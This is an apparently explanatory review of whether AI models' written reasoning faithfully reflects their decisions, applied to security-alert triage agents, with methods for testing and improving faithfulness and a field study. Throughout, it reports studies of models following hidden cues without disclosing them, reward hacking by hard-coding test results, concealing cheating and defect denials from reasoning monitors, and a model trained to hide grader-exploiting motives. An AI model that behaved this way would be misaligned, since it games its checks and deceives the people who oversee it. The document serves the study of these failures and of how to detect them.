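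The researchers varied where the information appeared and how directly it stated the user's view. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's view or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model had to infer the view. The wording was identical in both places.

Reasoning counted as disclosure only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Every model disclosed this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

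The models had not simply overlooked the cues in tool results. Across all the models, 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's view in each condition. Each of the 11 models asked to identify that view from the material alone was right more than 80% of the time.

Gema and colleagues also report how often a model follows a cue without disclosing it, as a share of all the cases that contain one:

silent following = share of cases that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

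In the invented triage test, the agent follows a false label without disclosing it in 0.30 × 0.70, or 21%, of alerts. This number is more useful to a SOC manager than the disclosure rate alone, because it would fall if the agent either followed false labels less often or disclosed them more often.

The results give a SOC reason for concern, because its agents receive severity labels, earlier verdicts and colleagues' notes through tools, and much of the rest as raw logs. The experiment differs greatly from triage, though. It asked about refugee policy, which has no correct answer, and supplied the user's politics, which would not be evidence about a login. The researchers also scripted the tool call, whereas a triage agent chooses what to look up. Results under the strict standard also depend on who applies it. A second language model that classified the same transcripts found more disclosure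 for every model, though the main pattern remained.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

A planted cue can expose an omission, but it cannot show whether the reasons in the text made any difference. For that, testers alter the reasoning itself and have the model answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed three such tests in 2023:

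- **Truncation:** cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer at once. If the answer is the same, the missing steps were not needed to reach it.
- **Corruption:** insert a mistake, such as "the device is registered to the company" when it is not, and let the model continue. If the verdict doesn't change, it probably did not depend on that statement.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the text without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, something in the exact wording may have carried information that a reader would not notice.

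Models' answers depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. A SOC that tests an agent on one kind of alert therefore cannot assume the result applies to other kinds.

The tests are not conclusive by themselves. A model might keep its verdict after a corruption because it corrected the error using the original record, which would be good behaviour. A tester can check for this by reading the continued text. An unchanged verdict after truncation may only mean that the case was easy. If the first sentence identifies a known malicious domain, the later sentences can be accurate without affecting the verdict.

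Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step separately and compared its importance with how important it looked. They stopped a model's reasoning after every step and had the model complete it 50 times from that point. For each stopping point, they counted how many of the 50 completions reached the answer that the model had originally given. Then:

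importance of a step = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error. The two remarks looked alike, but the first had no effect on the final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline, but much worse than the best score that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but did poorly on reasoning that ended in a right one. An analyst reviewing a correct verdict may therefore be unable to tell which sentence determined it. However, the experiment used small models on mathematics problems and did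 not test human readers.

A necessary step can also score near zero on this measure. Suppose an agent always looks for a travel booking and always closes the alert when it finds one. If testers stop it just before the search, it will still search in every completion and reach the same verdict, so the step will appear to add nothing. Testers would have to remove the booking from the records to find out whether it mattered.

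The same problem affects one of the paper's broader conclusions. When Du and colleagues switched on the smallest model's long-reasoning mode, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But every completion included fresh reasoning, so the model may instead have needed that reasoning and done it reliably.

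### The case that reasoning is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues combine results like these into a general argument. Its premises are roughly:

1. A text explains why a model gave an answer only if the text is faithful.
2. Chains of thought are often unfaithful.
3. Readers can easily mistake an unfaithful chain of thought for a faithful one.
4. Researchers nevertheless build methods and safety claims on the assumption that it is faithful.

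They conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it.

The first premise is hard to reject because their definition allows a faithful text to be a summary. But the premise is about explaining the model. A paragraph that points the analyst to a real sign-in record is useful evidence about the login even if the agent reached its verdict some other way.

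Three kinds of failure support the second premise. One is rationalisation, which occurred in the cue tests and in another case where researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

Another failure is silent correction. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment. The written steps do not lead to the final answer, so the model must have done some of the reasoning without writing it down.

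The last example is the hidden shortcut. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough remembered sum with a calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Because the description came after the answer, this shows that a model's later account can be wrong, which is a problem for rationales, but it is not evidence that reasoning written before an answer is unfaithful.

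This evidence shows that chains of thought can be unfaithful in several ways, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because most of the percentages come from cases where researchers planted a cue that was easy to follow. Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

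Their own table of failures qualifies the third premise. A careful reader can spot a silent correction because the steps contradict each other. Rationalisation is harder to catch because the reader has to rerun the case with the cue removed or changed. The table lists hidden shortcuts as detectable only by examining the model's internal activity. An analyst has time to read the written reasoning and perhaps rerun a case or two, so she could catch some of these failures but not all.

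To support the fourth premise, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from them. GPT-4o labelled 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, as relying on the reasoning to be an accurate account of the model's computation. This is a reason to worry about current practice, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Barez and colleagues still favour using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

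### When the task requires the reasoning

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues, and Von Arx and colleagues at METR (an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems), objected that the cue tests cover the wrong cases. They observed that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Following a cue such as "the answer is C" takes no work, so a model can do it without writing anything down. If following the cue required a long calculation, the model would probably have to work through it in the text, where a reader could see it.

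In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated Emmons and colleagues' test on 11 models from six families. The models followed simple cues without mentioning them at well above the baseline rate, but the rate stayed close to the baseline for cues that required computation. This supports the reply, at least for cues of this kind.

Alert work includes both kinds of task. The judgements below are estimates based on each task's structure, because none of these studies measured them.

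| Task | Does the agent need to reason in writing? |
|---|---|
| Recognising a domain on a list of known threats | No, one match settles it |
| Closing a familiar type of alert from a single record | Probably not, because a label or a well-known pattern can suggest the verdict at once |
| Decoding a command hidden under several layers of encoding | Probably, since each layer must come off before the next |
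| Tracing an intrusion through sign-in, file and network logs | Probably, since each search depends on what the last one found |
| Deciding whether to lock the account once the facts are known | Perhaps not, because it means weighing a few facts already on the page |

On this view, the condition holds best for long investigations and worst for first-line triage, which handles most alerts. Even a long investigation offers only partial protection, because a false "severity: critical" line could let the agent reach a verdict without tracing the intrusion. The agent would then no longer need the reasoning that would have shown its basis, and it could write up the investigation afterwards to justify the verdict.

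Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model, and newer models may need it for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and said that the model can do a much wider range of tasks without one than before. Google considers Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, though still legible and informative.

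A SOC can test whether an agent needs its written reasoning if the software lets it switch the reasoning off. It would run the agent on the same past alerts with and without a chain of thought and compare the verdicts with the known outcomes. If accuracy is the same, the agent does not need the reasoning for that kind of alert. If accuracy falls sharply without the reasoning, the agent partly relies on it, though the text may still omit a cue that affected the verdict.

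### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's chain of thought. Reward hacking means getting a good grade in training without doing the task as its designers intended.

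According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

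The 61% is the fall in suspicious words, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell much less. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase, it would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a drop of only 10%. The number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

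In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that models can leave cues out of their reasoning even without training pressure on the text. According to Young's summary, models rewarded in training for exploiting cues mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

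Vendors of triage agents could unintentionally create the same pressure. Suppose a vendor trains its agent on analysts' ratings, and analysts give low marks to reports that include the sentence "I relied mainly on the severity label". The agent could earn better marks by investigating more thoroughly, or by relying on the label as before and leaving that sentence out.

### Trying the test on alerts

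None of these experiments involved security alerts, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to how often a triage agent will omit its real reasons. Triage agents find their cues in tool results and raw records, and placing cues there lowered disclosure in the study by Gema and colleagues. But some investigations require many dependent steps, which should make the written reasoning more informative. The cues also differ, because those in the exam questions named one of four answers, while a severity label only makes one verdict more likely and is often legitimate evidence.

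A SOC can easily adapt the inserted-cue test. It needs a copy of its past alerts, permission to edit them and an agent it can rerun. It should plant the label in the field where real labels arrive, and score the chain of thought and the final report separately if it can see both. Other useful cues are a false note from a senior analyst and a false record that someone dismissed the same alert last week.

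Testers should plant a false "severity: critical" cue on benign alerts to see how the agent wastes analysts' time, and a false "severity: low" cue on real attacks to see how it might help an attacker. The rate at which the agent discloses the cue could be quite different in the two cases. A SOC with few confirmed attacks can use staged ones.

The test needs more alerts than the invented example uses. With 9 disclosures in 30 changed verdicts, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%. Narrowing that range to between 25% and 35% would take about 300 changed verdicts, which would require about 1,000 benign alerts if the agent followed the false label as often as in the example.

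## Making written explanations more faithful

If an agent follows a false severity label and leaves it out of its report, the developer can try to train the agent to disclose such influences. Developers can't directly reward reports for giving the agent's real reasons, because nobody has a list of those reasons to grade the reports against. Researchers therefore reward something they can measure, such as whether a reader can predict the model's other answers from its reasoning. Others translate the model's internal activity into text instead of trying to change its written reasoning.

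### Predicting the answer to an altered case

A good explanation of a verdict should help a reader predict what the model would have done if the facts had been different. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a training method. With planted cues, it works as follows:

1. Add a cue, such as the user's own opinion, to a question with two possible answers.
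2. Run the model on the question with and without the cue.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the cued question with the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to admit the influence of the cue. Allow up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
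5. Train the model to write more like the successful texts and less like the failed ones, then repeat.

The training penalises the model for reasoning that misleads the simulator, not for following a cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and hinted that it was not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" both before and after training. Before training, it noted her opinion but justified its answer on other grounds. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

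On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first recognised 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After training it recognised 87%, and it wrongly blamed the cue for less than 3% of the other answers. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise pass by confessing to every cue it saw. Hase and Potts combine the two rates in one score:

score = √(share of changed answers recognised × share of unchanged answers correctly cleared)

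Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. The best of several prompts asking another model, Qwen3-235B, for faithful reasoning scored 25 points lower than training did.

The gains were much smaller for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. Security records contain a lot of evidence against possible answers, such as a note that an analyst has ruled out malware.

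Hase and Potts also tried ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved, so the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. Training on cues did not help with these variations, nor did training on the variations help with cues.

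Success with cues is therefore evidence only that the text correctly states whether the cue changed the answer. The rest of the text could still be made up. In the doughnut case, the test confirms that the model would have answered "yes" without the hint, but not that it considered the husband's feelings before following the hint. The simulators were language models, so a sentence that helps them predict an answer may not help an analyst.

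### The same test on one alert

An engineer can run this kind of test by hand. Suppose an agent labels an email as phishing and explains that the sender's domain imitates a supplier's. If the domain was decisive, the verdict should change when the email comes from the supplier's real domain. The engineer substitutes the real domain everywhere the imitation appears, and updates the authentication results to match, to keep the record consistent. She runs each version ten times to account for random variation between runs.

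If the agent labels the original email phishing ten times and the altered version phishing once, the explanation was right about the domain. If it still labels the altered version phishing nine times, the explanation may be false, or the email may contain another sufficient reason, such as a link to a fake login page. To find out, she can test one version with the false domain but no link, and another with neither. If the agent labels the version with neither harmless but the version with only the false domain phishing, the domain was enough by itself and the explanation was incomplete. If it labels both versions harmless, the domain was not enough by itself, and the explanation left out the link, which was enough.

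She should also ask a colleague who has seen only the verdict to predict the result. Many people would guess, even without an explanation, that a genuine domain would clear the email, so the explanation deserves credit only for how much it improves on that guess. Hase and Potts make the same comparison, using a simulator that sees the answer but not the reasoning.

### Matching a model to its own description

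The email test starts from the reason that the explanation gives, whereas the cue tests start from a reason that researchers have planted. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models on comparisons of the first kind. They call the goal self-consistency, meaning that a model's answers to related inputs should fit together, and that its descriptions of its own behaviour should fit what it does. A function φ scores each group of answers, with 0 for consistent and −1 for inconsistent. One way to use it is to train the model to maximise:

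usual training objective + λ · average φ

A larger λ gives consistency more weight. To apply this to written reasoning, a developer changes the factor described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the new answer matches the one the reasoning implied.

The paper is an argument and reports no new experiments. Consistency is an appealing target because a developer can compare two outputs without knowing which is right. This is also a weakness, because an agent that escalates every alert and explains that it does so would be perfectly consistent but useless. Pres and colleagues mention a similar danger, that models may become so cautious that they never contradict themselves, and suggest training for helpfulness at the same time. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made purpose-built models more inclined to agree with users.

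Developers can also make an agent's statements consistent with its behaviour by changing either one. If an agent says that severity labels do not affect its verdicts when they do, training can correct the statement or stop the labels from affecting the verdicts. Pres and colleagues welcome both. Ignoring false labels would be an improvement, but the agent's later reports would then accurately describe only the retrained version, and an analyst could not use them to work out why last month's version closed an alert.

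### Reasoning that carries more information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that carries more information about the output. Their method needs no simulator and no labels for good or bad behaviour. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, each followed by an output. For output *o*ᵢ, with its own reasoning *z*ᵢ and prompt *x*, the reward is:

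*r*ᵢ = (1/length of *o*ᵢ) · [ log P(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( average over *k* of P(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

Suppose an agent writes four analyses of the Lisbon login, and one ends in "malicious". That verdict has a probability of 0.9 after its own analysis and 0.1 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability were 0.9 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the analysis made no difference. The agent would therefore learn nothing about explaining its verdict from an obvious case in which it always reaches the same one.

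The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much the outputs that follow a given text may change, which makes it harder for the model to invent a code that readers would not understand.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method mainly on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training. One was a small coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected results, and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning.

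| Training | Programs that cheat | Programs that are correct | Cheats that the monitor catches | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Method without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Longer reasoning hardly helped the monitor, so length does not explain the gain. Removing the limit let the monitor catch more cheats but raised its false alarms fivefold. It also resulted in fewer correct programs than the full method.

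The table also shows that results can improve for reasons other than better explanations. At the start, about 85 of every 100 programs cheated without the monitor catching them, and after the full method about 17 did. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, the number would have fallen to about 26 anyway, because the model cheated less. Most of the improvement was therefore what Anwar and colleagues call "replacement", in which both the model's reasoning and its behaviour change, rather than "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes it.

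In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and to conceal that it was doing so. Training reduced the share of denials from 55.6% to 24.5% and raised the share of denials the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. In both this test and the coding test, cutting the reasoning short changed the outputs more after training than before, which is some evidence that the outputs had come to depend more on the reasoning.

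That evidence is missing on three safety benchmarks, where nobody had degraded the model first. After training, monitors predicted more accurately whether the model's answer would be unsafe, but the measured influence of the reasoning on the answer did not increase. The researchers found that monitors improved because the model's reasoning less often contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that its answer then did not carry out. A buyer who saw only the improved monitoring score might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had more influence on the answer than before.

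### Translating internal activity into text

As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These hold information that may never appear in its written reasoning. Several groups have trained a second model to describe activations in words.

One approach trains the translator on questions with known answers. Researchers give a model an instruction, record its activations in the conversation that follows, and train the translator to answer questions about the instruction. *LatentQA* introduced a way to generate these question-and-answer pairs, because nobody has a ready-made collection of activations with correct descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained translators to take any question about another model's activations.

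The wording of a question can suggest an answer, though. If an engineer asks whether the severity label influenced the verdict, the translator may produce a plausible "yes" without using the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the questions changed the scores of their question-answering translators by up to 10% in either direction.

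The main method in that paper, which comes from Anthropic, uses no questions. It trains two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and teaches the reconstructor to match more closely.

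If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation, the quality of the match is:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A value of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect match. The Claude translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the description to be readable or true. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser also begins by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thinking, so sounding plausible is weak evidence that its later descriptions are true.

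Several checks provide better evidence. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the match, so the two copies were probably not exchanging a hidden code. Editing a description could also change the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

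In another check, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. A separate method that traces influence through the network supported this account. A triage agent could similarly reach a verdict before searching the logs, then disregard records that contradict it without mentioning them.

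Individual statements in the translations are much less reliable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about an awards ceremony on 9 March 2002, which a translator might render as "an award ceremony was held" or as a fluent claim with the wrong date. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translations made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training improved the match. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were right more often than isolated ones. An engineer can check claims about the input by reading it, but has no comparable record for checking claims about the model's reasons.

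Translators can also fail to report particular concepts that the activations contain, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but translations of 50 randomly chosen points in each response showed this suspicion less often than the responses themselves did. A SOC with both a model's written responses and translations of its activations would have reason to read both.

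Anthropic used translations in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using translations to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. Demand for such tools may grow as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

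A SOC that runs a downloadable model could use the translators that Anthropic has released for several such models, but the computation required would limit their use to selected cases. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every point in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigation that pulls a month of sign-in records could easily exceed that length.

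### What stands in for the truth

Each of these methods replaces the model's unknown basis with something observable, and a poor explanation can sometimes satisfy the replacement.

| Method | What stands in for the truth | How a poor explanation could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | The model's answers to altered inputs | It names the right factor but invents how the factor mattered |
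| Self-consistency | Agreement between descriptions and behaviour | It is too vague for any behaviour to contradict |
| Informative reasoning | How well the reasoning predicts the output | It announces the verdict early without giving the cause |
| Translation trained on questions | Answers that researchers already know | The translator guesses from the question |
| Translation trained on reconstruction | A close match to the original activation | It gets the theme right and the details wrong |

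Researchers can rule out some of these failures. For example, when Anwar and colleagues deleted places where the reasoning simply stated the final answer, the monitors did almost as well. But a model trained on any of these measures for long enough may learn new ways to satisfy it, so the final test should use a measure left out of training.

The closest researchers can get to a known correct answer is to train a model to know or do something specific, then check whether an explanation reveals it. In the secret-word task, training teaches a model a word that never appears in its output, and the translator has to recover the word from the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) used this task to find out when four translators could be trusted. Asking a translator to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. For answers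 in the translator's own words, the best-calibrated measure was how often 20 repeated answers agreed. When the tester could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one worked even better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder case, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of the software that grades AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the common motive behind the odd behaviour without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translator. Without it, the auditor succeeded in less than 3%, even with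 other tools for examining the model's internals.

That is a clear improvement, but the method still failed at least 85% of the time on a model known to have a hidden motive. The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers used. Translators trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

Tests with planted secrets can confirm a motive or a word but not a step-by-step account, because the researchers know what they trained into the model but not how the model carries it out. A planted habit may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that tests of activation oracles use questions tailored to each task, whose answers the testers know. An investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model would not know which questions to ask.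 The paper also argues that some results show explanations drawing on the translator's own processing instead of the monitored model's.

A SOC or its vendor could build a more demanding version for alerts. An engineer would train one copy of a downloadable model to close every alert that comes from the backup server, and leave a second copy unchanged. Investigators would then read explanations from both without knowing which copy is which or what kind of habit to look for. The unchanged copy is needed to catch false positives, since a method that reports a hidden habit in every model would always appear to succeed on the trained copy.

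## Evidence an operator can check

An analyst with a full queue can look up the facts that an explanation cites, but she cannot retrain a model or plant false labels to find out why it reached a verdict. An explanation is more verifiable the more easily she can confirm those facts without redoing the work.

An explanation can be faithful without being verifiable. Suppose a detector gives a file a high score and displays the exact weight of each of its 2,000 inputs. The display is faithful, but an operator can't add up 2,000 numbers during a shift, and doing so would only confirm the score, not show that the file is dangerous.

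An unfaithful explanation can still help an analyst resolve an alert. Suppose an agent calls a file malicious only because a label reads "severity: critical", but reports that the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) appears in a database of known malware. The analyst can compute the hash and look it up in a minute, and a match confirms the verdict.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make this distinction and argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what a system is good at. The analyst with the hash would be right about the file but might wrongly conclude that the agent bases its verdicts on hashes and trust it more next time.

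### The cost of checking

The definition of verifiability has to include cost, because an analyst with unlimited time could confirm almost anything. Suppose a full investigation takes *w* minutes and checking the explanation takes *c*. The check settles a share *q* of alerts, and the analyst investigates the rest from scratch. Then:

average time per alert = *c* + (1 − *q*)·*w*

Checking saves time only if the check time *c* is less than *q·w*, where *q* is the share of alerts the check settles and *w* is the time an investigation takes. If an investigation takes 15 minutes and a 3-minute check settles 80% of alerts, the average is 6 minutes per alert. If the check takes 12 minutes, it saves no time, and a busy analyst will be tempted to accept the verdict unchecked.

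In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found this kind of trade-off in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced this over-reliance. It also fell when the researchers made explanations easier to check or paid more for correct answers.

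How easily people can reach evidence can affect whether they check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people recruited online decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people followed them only 10% to 28% of the time.

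Adding a written explanation to the verdict and the AI's certainty reduced the share of participants who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. The study cannot show whether the evidence improved decisions, because everyone had access to it. Even with that access, participants accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts.

### Must an explanation be checkable to help?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their standard is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If an AI claims that a maze has a route to the exit but gives no explanation, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it in seconds, accept it if it works, and focus on the mazes where it fails.

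Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five cases, and complementary performance occurred in all five. It also occurred in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The five successes also came from mazes and question-answering, which, unlike many alerts, have definite answers.

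In the maze example, a valid route proves that the exit is reachable, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that the exit is unreachable. Similarly, one hash match can prove that a file is malicious, but hardly any single record can prove that a computer is clean. An analyst can therefore often check a reason for escalating an alert more easily than a reason for closing it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that information can help without verifying anything. Suppose every travel alert carries a note that the detector is unreliable for sales staff. The note gives no evidence of whether a thief made this login, but it could lead an analyst who knows the employee's habits to rely more on that knowledge. Guo and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how much it can improve decisions, whether or not the operator can confirm the answer.

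The income experiment by Behzad and colleagues partly supports their objection. People did better when they saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases than without any AI, although they could not use that figure to verify any individual answer. A note about reliability may be more useful in a SOC, where analysts often know things the system does not.

Guo and colleagues also suggest that a feature chart can help a person with limited time by letting her compare the highlighted features with her own understanding of the case. Relying on this comparison seems riskier, because a model can reach a wrong answer for reasons that look sensible.

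### A field study in a university SOC

Analysts at Sandia rarely opened a chart explaining their detector's output. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which security practitioners wanted explanations that help them verify alerts in context. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes what happened when a SOC at a large university got something closer to that.

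Two doctoral students worked there as first-tier analysts during a 14-month study and built an agent called the Companion. When given a ticket (the SOC's case file for an alert), the Companion looked up outside addresses in threat databases, searched the logs for the computer involved and traced that computer to its owner. It then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read records but not change them.

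The researchers offered the Companion to other analysts for the last four months. Six used it, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports these analysts filed on 108 tickets. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

At first the Companion gave the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. Their distrust was reasonable, because a language model can invent a lookup result that looks the same as a real one. Analysts could tell the difference only by running the lookup themselves, which was the work the Companion was supposed to save them.

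The researchers then changed the software so that each lookup also opened the source's web page and saved a screenshot. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have made up the image. Analysts could confirm a result by looking at the screenshot and attach it to their reports, as they already did with screenshots they took themselves.

The screenshots supplied provenance, a record of where a piece of evidence came from. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of sources from their documents, some participants still tried to guess how reliable a source was from its format, language or use of statistics.

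The researchers measured use of the drafts by scoring how much of each draft's wording remained in the filed report. The median was 50% before the screenshots and 96.7% afterwards. A score of 50% roughly means the analyst wrote her own report, since any two reports on the same incident share names and addresses. But the earlier figure comes from only three tickets, too few for a meaningful comparison.

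The growth in use is better evidence. The Companion handled almost none of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 48% in the last four. But screenshots were only one of the changes. The researchers added a new report layout in July, and analysts wrote their own instructions for the Companion. Median reuse was 98.2% with those instructions and 69.8% with the original ones. Screenshots also saved analysts from making their own for the file, so even analysts who never used them to check anything might have liked them.

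### Findings, verdicts and actions

Analysts used the Companion's findings more often than its judgement.

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's content | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |

The figure for recommended actions is inflated because it includes 38 tickets that the Companion judged benign, where it recommended no action and analysts had nothing to reject. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept its recommendation 36 times (51%).

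The Companion marked 40 tickets "uncertain". Analysts closed 26 of them as benign, left 12 as uncertain and judged two malicious. Fifteen of the 26 benign tickets involved Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private network reachable from the internet through servers run by the company Cloudflare. Attackers use tunnels to control computers they have broken into, but students also set them up for ordinary reasons. The analysts knew that tunnels were common on this campus, but the Companion had no tool that provided this information.

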